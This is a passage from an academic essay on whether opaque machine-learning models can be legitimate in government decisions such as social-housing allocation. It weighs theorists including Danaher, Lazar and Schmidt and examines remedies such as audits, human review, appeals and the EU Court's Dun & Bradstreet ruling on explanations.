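He supports premise 5 with Estlund's requirement that a procedure's justification be accessible and comprehensible to the people under it, and says that many other theories of legitimacy include something similar. This supports the premise less than it seems to, because Estlund's citizens need acceptable grounds for deferring to an expert, and they can have those without following the expert's reasoning. The council might have such grounds without understanding the model. It could, for example, randomly split applicants into two groups, allocate half the flats to one group by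 model and half to the other by caseworker, and find far fewer nights of homelessness in the model's group. If a resident accepts this evidence, Estlund's objection to experts doesn't justify a further demand to understand the model.

Danaher could reply that opacity leaves room for reasonable doubt. Even if the model outperformed the caseworkers overall, it may have learned from records kept by staff who distrusted people from certain neighbourhoods. Estlund has a similar worry about educated voters, whose knowledge might come with biases. Under a points system, a critic could look up how many points a neighbourhood was worth. Tests of an opaque model can reduce the doubt, but nobody can resolve it by reading the model.

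Danaher gives three reasons for premise 6: secrecy, the complexity of machine learning, and the building of new algorithms on top of older ones written by other teams. Because of this layering, a person who understood one algorithm would still not understand the whole. He accepts that developers could in principle build systems that people understand, but he thinks this is exceptionally difficult and seems to involve trade-offs. He also notes that researchers often call a model interpretable if trained colleagues can interpret it. That standard is too low for politics, because citizens are back under epistocracy if only an elite of programmers understands the system.

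The premise is a generalisation about where governments are heading, and it has exceptions. One is the queueing policy for Los Angeles, which also comes from machine learning but is fairly easy to follow. Danaher's argument therefore applies to a city that adopts an opaque model, but does not establish whether the city had to adopt one.

Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to illustrate how people come to depend on a system they cannot follow. A traditional storekeeper puts books with books and sorts them by title or subject, so a new worker can guess where to look. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system tags each arriving item with a barcode and assigns it to any shelf with room, so very different products end up side by side. The method apparently wastes less and moves stock faster, but workers cannot fill an order until an algorithm has plotted a route through the shelves. They know what the system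 is for and roughly how it works, but no human could keep track of all the barcodes and shelf space. Danaher fears that officials could likewise adopt fairly simple systems for public decision-making and gradually come to rely on ones that no one can follow.

The warehouse is a good example of dependence but a weaker one of opacity. A worker who asks why a kettle is next to a novel can be told that there was room on the shelf, but the refused applicant has no comparable explanation. A shelf plan also involves no public authority, unlike Danaher's next example.

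### The tax-evasion algorithm

Suppose a revenue agency uses a complicated algorithm to look for tax evasion. Danaher asks whether it would be enough for people to know that the system identifies those most likely to be evading tax, as the warehouse workers know the purpose of theirs, or whether they also need to know which factors trigger it. A defender of ends-only control would say that knowing the purpose is enough, because most citizens want the agency to catch evaders, their representatives can vote to fund the system, and the agency can publish how much money it recovers.

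Danaher thinks it should not be enough to tell people that an opaque system is more likely to reach the preferred outcomes. In his view, an agency cannot legitimately exercise coercive authority over them on that basis, because doing so does not respect their moral equality. People must be able to scrutinise and critically engage with the factors that make the system more likely to reach those outcomes. He says they need to understand more than its general rationale, though not in extremely fine detail.

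Danaher directly rejects ends-only control. He grants that the system has a good purpose and achieves it, but he still thinks the agency owes people something more. He would probably also want more than the general account that Coglianese and Lehr think can satisfy United States law.

How much more Danaher wants is less clear. Suppose the housing council publishes a list of the model's 300 variables, including time spent in hospital. The applicant, who has been in hospital twice, now knows that her stays may have counted, but not whether they raised or lowered her estimate. That may even depend on her age and on how her last tenancy ended. The list is enough if Danaher only wants people to know what the factors are, but not if he wants them to know how the factors count. The second reading fits his words better, since it is hard to engage critically with a factor without knowing which way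 it moves the estimate.

His conclusion is stronger for housing than for at least some tax systems. If the algorithm only selects people for an audit, an official still has to examine their accounts and find undeclared income before demanding payment, and that finding comes with reasons. In the constructed city, no such step comes between the prediction and the refusal. So if someone facing an audit should get more than a general rationale, someone refused a home presumably should too.

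### What Danaher concedes

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and outcomes, and that judging it by either one alone leads to odd conclusions. Someone who cared only about outcomes might accept an inquiry that got more accurate testimony by treating witnesses cruelly, while a concern only for procedure might lead someone to accept a respectful process that clearly led to a bad decision.

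He therefore treats opacity as one drawback to weigh against a system's benefits. Algorithms can find patterns in financial records that an understaffed revenue agency would miss, and they already predict better than human experts in certain fields. They may also improve the procedure itself. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' implicit biases, and suggests that some members of the privileged majority may dislike it for this reason. Danaher does not endorse the argument, because programmers can build biases into an algorithm, but he thinks careful design might reduce them. In that case an opaque system could be fairer in some respects than the officials it replaced.

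These concessions limit what his argument shows. He concludes that opaque systems threaten legitimacy, but a threatened procedure may still be legitimate on balance. He doubts that human review or other remedies would fully solve the problem. He ends by saying that society may have to accept the loss to get other benefits, but should be sure it can live with the trade-off.

### Seeing that the vote has counted

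Other political theorists reach a similar verdict from Christiano's principle of publicity, although his division of labour gave some of the best support for giving citizens control over ends alone. The principle holds that people must be able to see that public institutions treat them as equals. People disagree about justice, make mistakes about one another's interests and tend to favour their own, so a person who cannot see how an institution treats her has little reason to trust it. Publicity in this sense does not require total openness, and a court may, for example, close a hearing to protect a child.

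Christiano applies the principle mainly to legislatures. The authority of administrative agencies is more derivative, because their job is to serve the aims the legislature chose. The theorists who extend his account to machine learning infer that an agency's decisions must serve those aims and rest on reasons that connect them with the facts of the case, and that these reasons must be accessible to the people affected and to others. They add that officials also develop the law as they apply it, so the case for publicity still applies after the legislature has voted.

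Danaher derives the demand for reasons from the respect that authorities owe each citizen, whatever the goal, whereas here it comes partly from the vote itself. When a council chooses to minimise nights of homelessness, residents gain an interest in knowing whether each refusal serves that goal. Defenders of ends-only control therefore cannot cite the vote as a reason to leave the refusals unexplained.

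These theorists object to two features of machine learning. The first is that a model judges a person by her statistical similarity to others. The police should fine a motorist for breaking the speed limit, and it would be wrong to fine him because sports cars often speed and he drives one. The second is that people cannot find out the reasons for a model's decision, even when those reasons would be acceptable.

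The first objection is weaker in the housing case. Whether a driver was speeding is a fact about what that driver did, but the council wants to predict how many nights of homelessness a flat would prevent next year. Anyone making that prediction, including an experienced caseworker, has to draw on how similar people have fared. Statistical reasons are therefore roughly the right kind for the council's goal, even if some, such as the income of an applicant's neighbours, should not be used.

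The second objection is stronger. If the model estimated that a flat would save the applicant 90 nights, the council can show her that this was too few to qualify, which connects its refusal to the goal. But she cannot tell whether the estimate reflects her circumstances or a mistake about them.

### The duties of those who govern

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. He thinks any such power is in tension with liberty, equality and collective self-government, so its holders must show what good their decisions do, how they reach them, and who gave them the right to decide. Showing that homelessness fell by 20% meets only the first requirement. Lazar argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

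Lazar derives a publicity requirement from the other two questions. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether those in power are using that power legitimately and with proper authority. He thinks publicity is part of what legitimacy is, and supports this with the example of a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a constable orders someone to pick up litter, but cannot show that he has any authority to do so. Lazar concludes that the town tried to authorise its constables and failed.

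Lazar's comparison between authorisation and consent bears most directly on the housing vote. Consent makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, but it may not if the person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. He thinks the same holds when citizens authorise someone to exercise power in secret. The housing council, however, knows that it is adopting a model nobody can follow. It is more like a patient who agrees to take a drug after her doctor explains that it works better than the alternative but that nobody knows why. Such consent surely has some moral force, although the councillors, unlike the patient, are deciding for 10,000 other people.

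Lazar also makes an argument that applies even if the council is fully informed about the opacity. Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and does very well by luck governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks a community that relies on opaque processes is less self-governing for the same reason. The comparison is harsh on a tested model, since the horoscope succeeds by chance and the model may not. But it does bring out a limit of the yearly totals, which don't show why the model favours certain people. Councillors who don't know those reasons cannot endorse or reject them.

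Danaher focuses on explanations to the citizen under coercive authority, whereas Lazar thinks authorities owe them primarily to the whole political community, which authorised the power and is wronged if anyone abuses it. Lazar also includes the subjects of decisions among those with a claim to explanation, and his account of due process would let a person see the evidence and reasons behind an adverse decision and answer them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) therefore slightly overstates the contrast when it summarises his position as a collective duty that is not about individuals understanding their own outcomes. Still, his emphasis on the community lets him answer the worry that people will game a system they understand, since officials can explain it confidentially to elected representatives.

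Lazar also asks for a different kind of explanation. He says publicity does not require a detailed technical account of how an inscrutable model works. Without one, the housing council could still say what rule it applies, what data the developers used and whether the data are appropriate evidence, who made each important choice and who authorised them to. Its testers could check whether irrelevant details influenced the applicant's estimate and whether the decision to refuse her was robust. Suppose the developers trained two models with equal overall accuracy, one of which would have given her a flat. If an engineer picked the other arbitrarily, residents and the applicant would want to know.

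On this account an opaque model could meet much of the publicity requirement, and Danaher's general pessimism would be too strong. But Lazar also wants evidence that a system makes the right decisions for the right reasons, and he wants developers to identify, where possible, how much each feature contributes to a decision. Testers can gather some of this evidence from outside. If the model is as complex as the constructed one, they cannot gather enough to explain why one applicant's estimate was 90, so part of the deficit remains even on the more permissive view.

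### Fair results and trustworthy institutions

*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* argues that opacity can also damage the legitimacy of police forces and courts by making them less worthy of trust. An institution is fully trustworthy if it is competent, if its rules and incentives reliably make it do what people depend on it to do, and if it gives them adequate reason to believe both. Opacity undermines the last condition even when the algorithm is accurate and fair, because the institution cannot show that it is.

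The paper argues that publishing the council's results for each group, as a defender of ends-only control might suggest, would show how benefits fall across the population but not whether the process wronged someone. It uses the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument about "compounding injustice". If Black children leave school early because their schools are bad, and a court's algorithm then treats early leavers as likely reoffenders, the earlier injustice becomes a reason for worse treatment now.

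The housing model could do something similar. Suppose some landlords evicted Black tenants unfairly, and the model learned that people with past evictions tend to lose their next tenancy. It would then predict that a flat saves these tenants fewer nights and give the flat to someone else. The prediction might be correct, and the district totals might look fair because other Black applicants received flats. To discover the problem, someone would have to know that the unfair evictions had lowered these applicants' estimates.

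This objection to opacity depends more on circumstances than Danaher's does. If an independent auditor could give residents good evidence that the housing office was competent and fair, they would have much less reason to distrust it, even if no one understood the model. Danaher would still find the process deficient.

### What a more democratic vote would restore

Schmidt's criteria help separate these complaints, none of which is about efficacy. Danaher's complaint is mainly about transparency, although disclosure alone would not satisfy him. His demand for participation also concerns openness and inclusiveness.

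A more democratic vote would give people more say in the goal. They could also vote on some of the means, for example to keep psychiatric records out of the model. But they would understand no better how the model combined the remaining variables. For Danaher, the vote therefore restores some of the lost participation but almost none of the lost comprehension.

According to the argument from public equality, an opaque process falls short on transparency and on the part of accountability that consists of giving and discussing reasons. A better vote does not fix this and may make it matter more, because the more carefully residents have chosen a goal, the more they lose if they cannot tell whether particular decisions serve it. The argument from trust leads to a similar conclusion, since even a landslide vote for a goal is no evidence that the housing office pursues it competently or fairly.

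Lazar's complaint is mostly about accountability, along with transparency about rules, evidence and responsibility. A better vote would do more to answer this complaint, if it covered more than the goal. The council could authorise the data, the one-year period and a rule for choosing between equally accurate models, and could name the official who answers for mistakes. This would supply much of the authority that Lazar thinks is missing when developers settle these matters alone. It would also move the city away from ends-only control, because the council would be deciding means as well.

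Suppose, finally, that every resident, including all 10,000 applicants, voted for both the goal and the opaque model, knowing that nobody could explain its decisions. The refused applicant would then have agreed in advance to go without an explanation, and on Lazar's comparison with consent this would weaken her complaint. She still couldn't tell whether refusing her served the goal she voted for. A woman who moved to the city the following year, lost her home and received the same refusal would have a stronger complaint, because she never agreed to go without an explanation. Residents can give a council authority over newcomers, but it is harder to see how they could waive an explanation that the council owes her.

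## The view that institutions around the algorithm can supply what it lacks

If the council owes the newcomer an explanation that other residents cannot waive for her, it might be able to provide one without understanding the model. Schmidt's criteria apply to the whole process, and the model is only one step in it. Officials choose the data, auditors can test the results, and an appeal panel can hear complaints. All of them can give reasons and answer for what they do. On this view, the whole process can be accountable even if nobody can read the model.

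Criminal trials are a partial precedent for relying on institutions to make an opaque decision legitimate. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and the law generally forbids jurors to disclose their discussions. The trial is still open to scrutiny, because the rules of evidence are public, a judge directs the jury in open court, and the Court of Appeal can quash a conviction. But jurors are people who hear the same evidence as the defendant and weigh it in ordinary terms, which a model that combines 300 variables does not do. The institutions around such a model therefore have more to compensate for.

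Anyone who takes this view gives up ends-only control, since officials and appeal panels would answer for the means as well as the goal.

### Six threats and their remedies

*Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) applies input, throughput and output legitimacy to governments that use algorithms, and identifies six threats to legitimacy. *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur* ("The legitimacy of algorithmic government"; Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens, 2021) sets out an earlier version of the scheme, describing two threats to each kind of legitimacy and suggesting remedies.

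On the input side, elected representatives may lose control of the algorithm. Ministers and members of parliament often know too little to ask the politically important questions, while developers make political choices without noticing. A learning algorithm may also develop new patterns after parliament has approved it. The remedies include expert staff for parliament, officials who can recognise when a design choice is sensitive enough to refer to politicians, and a refusal by governments to use commercial algorithms unless it is entirely clear how they work. Government may also stop responding directly to citizens. Dutch planning law lets anyone comment on a proposed development, but officials tend to treat the design of an algorithm as technical work and not ask for comments. Meijer and colleagues want citizens to take part in design and monitoring.

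The first throughput threat is that decisions fall short of the standards of proper administration, for example because programmers who know little law translate it badly into code. Lawyers should therefore assess a system before an agency uses it, and an outside supervisor should check that they have done so. The second threat is a failure of checks and balances. Courts and inspectors may be unable to see the decision rules, and responsibility can "evaporate" among the agency, the developer, the suppliers of data and whoever trained the model. The remedies are more transparency and a clear statement of who is responsible for what.

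On the output side, an algorithm may cost a lot and achieve little, which calls for cost–benefit analyses and periodic audits. It may also cause harm, which Meijer and colleagues take to include bias and the loss of human contact. They recommend critical outsiders on design teams, impact assessments, and a legal right to reach a person who can reconsider a decision.

Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer conclude that there is "no silver bullet". The remedies address different problems. An audit can find bias, but it does not give councillors the expertise to choose a goal, and giving them that expertise does not help someone whose file contains a mistake. Some remedies need legislation, while others need more staff or different working habits. Meijer and colleagues add that public algorithms often draw on one another and on data held by several organisations, so even an agency that supervises its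 own system well may not know what has gone into it.

Some of their labels differ from Schmidt's. They put the right to challenge a decision under output, because they treat the loss of human contact as a bad result. On Schmidt's criteria, that right belongs under accountability, which is part of throughput. This matters if someone claims that good output makes up for poor throughput, because an appeal procedure would count as output under their labels and as throughput under hers. The mechanisms below therefore follow Schmidt's criteria.

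### The legitimacy gap

Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger argue in *The legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making in the public sector* (2021) that familiar demands for fair, accountable and transparent algorithms do not address a more basic problem. As Prien explains in *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*, they start from the fact that designers can change a system's parameters in advance to obtain certain outcomes. They think this makes it uncertain what officials can claim to know when making decisions, so the traditional basis of legitimacy in public administration is no longer enough.

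Suppose a benefits agency screens 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. With a low threshold, its model flags 180 of the fraudulent claims and 900 honest ones. With a high threshold, it flags 120 fraudulent claims and 200 honest ones. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether catching 60 more frauds is worth investigating 700 more honest people. Caseworkers also make both kinds of error, but nobody can set their error rates beforehand. Because someone can set the model's error rates, the agency has to justify the setting, and it cannot do so by pointing out that its staff followed the rules.

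König and Wenzelburger propose involving stakeholders in deciding whether to adopt a system and how to design it. On Schmidt's criteria, this mainly serves inclusiveness and openness. It can also add input legitimacy if the participants can change the threshold or reject the system. It does not explain the system's individual decisions, and it slows the process, which reduces efficacy if the participants cannot agree.

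Their model also depends on a critical civil society, journalism and a public that knows something about algorithms. These conditions are hard to meet for homeless applicants, who have little time to learn about error rates and may have no organisation to speak for them. A housing charity could represent them, but its interests may differ from theirs, for instance if it runs hostels and the algorithm places people directly in flats.

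### Publishing the design choices

The simplest mechanism is for the council to publish and defend its design choices. It can explain why it counts nights over one year, which data it excludes and how it treats missing records. This serves transparency and the part of accountability that involves giving information. Publishing a draft and answering comments would also serve openness.

Much of Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* relies on publishing the principles and rules a system follows. He thinks people need reasons they can understand, but that engineers need not be able to explain every output. Where they can't, an agency can offer what he calls credible substitutes: published principles about what the system will and won't do, short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to request a review. He wants plain-language rulebooks that list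 the factors which predictably matter, with a log of every change and the reasons for it. His test is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the system does in their lives, and predict its decisions well enough to act.

The housing model could pass the first two parts of this test but would probably fail the third. An applicant who reads the rulebook learns that previous tenancies matter, but she cannot work out whether she is likely to get a flat or whether moving in with her sister for a month would harm her chances.

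Abiri writes about perceived legitimacy, which limits what his substitutes can establish. He cites a survey study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legality alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made respondents see even online censorship as more legitimate. Visible fairness, such as respectful treatment and a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. So orderly rules can make people more accepting of power that remains unaccountable. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations can win deference by displaying policies and review boards that change little in practice. Danaher's objection would still stand even if the letters and rulebooks convinced everyone, because he is concerned with what people are owed.

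### Independent audit

Outsiders can check whether the published account is true. Meijer and colleagues endorse a proposal for periodic audits, in which an external party would examine how an algorithm works, whether it serves its purpose and whether it leaves room for individual circumstances. The audits have to be periodic because a learning system may have changed since the last one, and even a fixed model can become less accurate as the city changes.

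An auditor could also test the causal estimate behind the housing decision. Suppose the model predicts that a flat would spare each of 100 borderline applicants about 100 nights of homelessness over a year, and the council gives 50 of them flats by lottery. Over that year, those with flats spend an average of 60 nights homeless and those without spend 155. The difference of 95 is close to the prediction, whereas a difference of 30 would suggest that the prediction was far too high. The lottery does little harm, because the model ranks these applicants almost equally anyway. With only 50 people in each group, though, chance could change the result by a fair amount, and the test covers only borderline cases. It also measures an average, so it cannot show that the estimate for any one applicant was right.

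Audit serves accountability if the auditor reports to a body that can act, such as a council committee with the power to suspend the model. Without such a body, it only provides information. It serves transparency indirectly, since residents learn that someone competent has examined the model. It does little for openness or inclusiveness unless the auditor takes complaints or lets tenants' groups propose tests. An audit also does not tell the refused applicant why she was refused, although a good audit gives her grounds to trust the office.

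Auditors may lack time, skill and access. Georgetown Law's *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) describes American administrative oversight as already strained by opacity, unequal influence, paralysing procedures and inaction before the recent influx of automated tools made things worse. Another layer of review could slow such a system without making it more accountable.

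### Human review

The council could also require a caseworker to look at every decision before it takes effect. Danaher sorts such arrangements using a distinction from the debate about military drones, which he illustrates with a tax authority. With a human in the loop, the algorithm selects people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it searches the records continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses, and officials choose whether to carry them out. With humans out of the loop, the algorithm runs without anyone intervening.

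Danaher doubts that the first two arrangements help much when humans cannot interpret the system. A reviewer who doesn't know why the model estimated 90 nights is, in his words, "ill-equipped to second-guess" it. She may approve everything, which adds nothing, or overrule the model on instinct. Her changes will probably make the allocation worse on average, since the city adopted the model because it predicted better than caseworkers. Meijer and colleagues similarly worry that the human role shrinks to applying the algorithm's advice.

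The doubt is strongest about the estimate itself. A caseworker can still check the facts that went into it. She may notice that the applicant has been confused in the file with someone of the same name, or learn something the data do not record, such as that the applicant is fleeing a violent partner. She also gives the applicant someone to talk to.

Officials who review decisions can also refuse to carry them out. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on disagreement and resistance among its officials, and that algorithmic government threatens this. A caseworker who thinks the model is treating refugees badly can object, delay or talk to a journalist. This is a reason to keep people in the process even if they rarely improve a particular decision. But they can resist effectively only if they see enough cases to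 notice a pattern and can speak up without losing their jobs.

Human review improves accountability by making a named caseworker responsible for each decision, and it improves openness if applicants can talk to her before she signs. It adds little transparency about the model. It also reduces efficacy, because spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 files takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and ten minutes is hardly enough to find anything unusual. A more thorough caseworker could form her own view of each applicant and write down her reasons. The applicant would then have a real explanation, but the caseworker would be allocating the flats, with the model only advising her.

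### Appeals that can change the decision

An appeal directs human attention to the cases where someone believes there is a mistake. Contestation here means an affected person's power to demand reasons, challenge a decision and have it changed. To secure that power, Abiri asks for accessible channels, an impartial reviewer, short published deadlines and remedies that correct the outcome. He argues that silence should not count as refusal, and that reviewers should have guaranteed access to the information they need, including material about the model, and respond to each substantial point. He also wants a public register of appeals and their results, so that repeated complaints lead to changes in the rules.

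His cautionary example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Citing the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, he notes that the Board has improved transparency but that its reliance on Meta can limit its independence, its access to data and the effect of its rulings. A housing panel that relied on the model's vendor for evidence would have the same weakness.

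Of the mechanisms so far, an appeal does the most for accountability, because it combines information and discussion with a consequence. Anyone with a complaint can appeal, but the process is less inclusive than it looks, because people with a support worker or a lawyer are more likely to use it. It also reduces efficacy. If one in ten refused applicants appealed, the panel would have 900 cases, and because there are only 1,000 flats, the council would have to hold some back for appellants who win.

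How much an appeal adds to transparency depends on what the appellant can find out beforehand. Seeing her file lets her challenge a wrong date of birth, but she can hardly challenge an estimate of 90 nights if she knows only the number.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this connection between explanation and appeal in February 2025. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires. The firm argued that this information was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The Vienna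 city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, considered that the firm had already met its obligation by telling CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", so she went to court again.

The expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that a person subject to a solely automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. The firm must provide it even if the system is complex. Its purpose is to let her express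 her point of view and contest the decision, which she cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

The judges added that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK how much a change in her personal data would have changed the result. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person affected may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

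This remedy works well even for an opaque model. To tell the housing applicant that she would have qualified without her past eviction, an official only has to change that entry and run the model again, without knowing how it combines the variables. So if the constructed city were in the EU, the council could not use the model's complexity as an excuse, but it might be able to satisfy the law without making the model any easier to understand.

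It is uncertain how much this gives the applicant. The judgment requires that she can understand which of her data the system used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it does not bind the Court. Telling her that changing one entry would have reversed the result partly explains how the model used that entry, but not why it matters so much or what the other variables contributed. On Schmidt's criteria, the ruling improves transparency for the individual and makes appeals more useful for accountability, but it gives the public no say in the system's design.

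### AI courts

A more ambitious proposal would create new institutions for AI as a whole. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) starts from Anthropic's method of training language models on written principles. He argues that a company's constitution leaves two deficits. He divides the first, opacity, into not knowing the general rules built into a system and not knowing what drove a particular decision. He calls the second the political community deficit, meaning that the system's authority does not come from a public that shares values and argues over its rules.

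Under Abiri's proposal, citizens would draft the constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it to train any frontier model operating in that jurisdiction. The proposal also includes AI courts and a compliance system. Abiri presents this as a thought experiment and asks readers to assume that AI will greatly change who holds power and that training on written principles works as its developers claim.

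Courts would matter because written principles are vague. If a principle protected people who had sought psychiatric help, for instance, a court could hear from patients, developers and the housing office, and rule that the principle also covers what a model infers from prescriptions. The ruling would give later developers a precedent and auditors something definite to test.

The drafting stage would serve inclusiveness and openness, and possibly input legitimacy, if the participants were representative and their text bound the developers. The court would serve accountability, and its published judgments would make the principles more transparent. It would do much less for an individual because, as Abiri concedes, the reasoning behind a specific decision often remains inscrutable even when the principles are clear. Efficacy might also suffer, since each ruling could require new training or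 tests, and developers would face a different constitution in every jurisdiction.

The technical part also doesn't transfer easily to the housing case. Anthropic's method relies on a model that can process written principles, and a model that predicts nights of homelessness from a table of records can't do that. Engineers would have to turn each principle into an excluded variable, a constraint or a test, and someone would have to check that the result matches the principle.

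### When the stated reason is not the real one

All these mechanisms rely to some extent on people's explanations of the model. The main weakness of the institutional view is that an explanation can be clear and sensible but wrong about what produced the decision.

CK's case is a simple example. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's account was false. The information the firm gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling led the operator to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice replied that the firm must explain any difference between the actual profiling and the result it reported to her. That requirement is right, but CK had grounds for suspicion only because the explanation contradicted the outcome. She would have had none if the firm had given her a low score and a plausible but false reason for it.

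An opaque model can lead even honest officials into this mistake. Suppose the housing office writes letters to applicants using a simple points table that imitates the model. The table agrees with the model in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, but a table that refused everyone would agree in 9,000, because the model refuses nine applicants in ten. In the 500 cases where they disagree, the table would explain a decision that the model did not make. Even when both refuse the same woman, the table may do so because of her short tenancies and the model because of her neighbourhood. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Abiri cites, argues that trying to explain such models can perpetuate bad practice, and that governments should use models people can interpret from the start for high-stakes decisions.

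Auditors can test some stated reasons by removing the entry cited in a letter. But if an applicant has both an eviction and two hospital stays, her estimate might stay at 90 when auditors remove only one of these entries and rise to 120 when they remove both. Testing one entry at a time would suggest that neither mattered. With 300 variables, there are 44,850 pairs to test and many more combinations of three. Even when auditors find a change that would have reversed the result, there may be many others, and the office can choose to report the least embarrassing one.

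Systems that write their own explanations have the same problem. A language model can give fluent reasons for a refusal, but they may not describe what led to it. Human officials also give false reasons, sometimes without realising it, but an appeal panel can question an official, compare her answers with her emails and ask colleagues what she said at the time. With a model, the panel's only evidence comes from tests of the model's behaviour and whatever researchers can learn about its internal workings, and this evidence is not enough in the constructed city.

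### The housing office with these institutions

Suppose the council adopts all these measures except the national AI courts. Before voting, it hears from shelters and homeless people about the one-year period and the use of hospital records, and publishes its reasons for each choice. An independent auditor tests the model twice a year and can ask a council committee to suspend it. Caseworkers check the facts in each file. The council holds back 20 of the 1,000 flats for people who win an appeal.

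The refused applicant now gets a letter with the reason for the decision, the data in her file and instructions for appealing. The model estimated that a flat would save her 90 nights, and the lowest successful estimate in her district was 100. Without an eviction recorded three years ago, her estimate would have been 108. She appeals, explaining that a judge dismissed the landlord's claim and she was never evicted. The panel confirms this, corrects the record, runs the model again and gives her one of the reserved flats. She has had a reason she could use and a remedy that mattered, although nobody has learned how the model works.

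The process now does much better on accountability, openness and inclusiveness. It is more transparent about the rules and somewhat more transparent about individual decisions. But it is also slower and more expensive, and 20 households wait for flats that the council could have filled on the first day. The process might be close to good enough for Lazar, who wants the community to be able to check that officials use their power properly.

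Now suppose that the eviction was real and the landlord acted lawfully. The applicant accepts the record but asks why it should lower her estimate by 18 nights. The auditor can tell her that people with past evictions have tended to lose their next tenancy sooner, so some reduction is reasonable. But a reduction of 5 nights would have left her estimate at 103, and she would have had a flat. Neither the auditor nor the panel can say why the right figure for her was 18. The panel could decide that her circumstances justify a flat anyway and give its own reasons, but it would then be replacing the model's estimate with its own judgement, and would have to explain that to whoever was next in line for the flat.

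## The view that process quality is the wrong test

The panel's failure to justify those 18 nights counts against the city only if the quality of a process affects legitimacy. Some writers doubt that it does, and others doubt it when an algorithm makes the decision.

### Steffek on good procedure

In *The limits of proceduralism* (2019), the political scientist Jens Steffek criticises the idea that throughput is a separate kind of legitimacy. He sees it as part of a wider shift in his field from the content of decisions to the procedures for making them. The idea has spread. In *How to Produce and Measure Throughput Legitimacy?* (2021), Caby and Frehen found 98 articles and book chapters on it by January 2020, 45 of them from the previous two years. They attribute this partly to definitions by Schmidt and others that made the concept easier to apply.

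According to Schmidt and Wood, Steffek regards throughput as a hybrid of input and output that lacks the moral force of either. This criticism might apply to the housing appeals. Suppose the panel overturns 20 mistaken refusals, so that 20 flats go to people who benefit more from them. The yearly total of nights of homelessness, which is output, already reflects that gain. If the council also claims credit for the appeals under throughput, it counts the same gain twice. A hearing for tenants' groups seems to matter because it brings their wishes to the council, which sounds like input.

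Steffek also complains that throughput legitimacy requires institutions to comply with standards of good governance but does not prompt more fundamental questions. A housing office could publish every rule, pass every audit and answer every appeal within a week without anyone asking why a city with 10,000 homeless applicants has only 1,000 flats for them.

Finally, Steffek thinks "procedural fine-tuning" is unlikely to help with what people resent. Populist movements from Finland to Greece talk about national identity, religion and the fair distribution of wealth, and the European Union has struggled with mass migration and economic stagnation. He may be right, but his claim is a conjecture about perceived legitimacy. The council might still owe the refused applicant a reason even if no voter cared about procedure.

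Other research on the Union gives him some support. Parker, whom Schmidt and Wood also discuss, studied a procedure in which member states review one another's policies. Many groups seemed to take part, but national governments kept most of the power. *The Dilemmas of Pursuing 'Throughput Legitimacy' through Participatory Mechanisms* (Iusmen and Boswell 2017) compares two schemes for involving civil society in the work of technocratic bodies. One was for show and the other was close to best practice, yet both relied on private negotiation to keep the participants' support. An agency may therefore have to give up some transparency to achieve openness to civil society.

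Schmidt and Wood accept that their criteria can conflict. They want people to judge throughput as a whole rather than treat it as a checklist or weight every criterion equally. This is sensible, but it makes the test hard to apply. Two fair-minded assessors could disagree about whether a housing office that publishes everything but consults nobody should rank above one that consults everybody but publishes little. Caby and Frehen also find problems in how researchers measure throughput, and call for more precise indicators.

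### Schmidt and Wood's defence

Schmidt and Wood say they largely accept the theoretical critique, but they reply that Steffek asks too much of the concept, because good procedure was only meant to complement participation and results. They think those two standards are too crude by themselves. Citizens choose their representatives mainly at the national level, so the Union is almost bound to fail a test of input, and a reformer learns little from that failure about what to change.

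They point to two studies of what happens between elections and finished policies. Sandra Kröger surveyed and interviewed European interest groups and found that some, particularly anti-poverty and environmental groups, were rather remote from the members they spoke for. Coen and Katsaitis found that think tanks gave evidence to European Parliament committees most often, and that groups without recognised expertise dropped out as discussions became more specific. Someone who looked only at the elections and the policies would have missed both problems.

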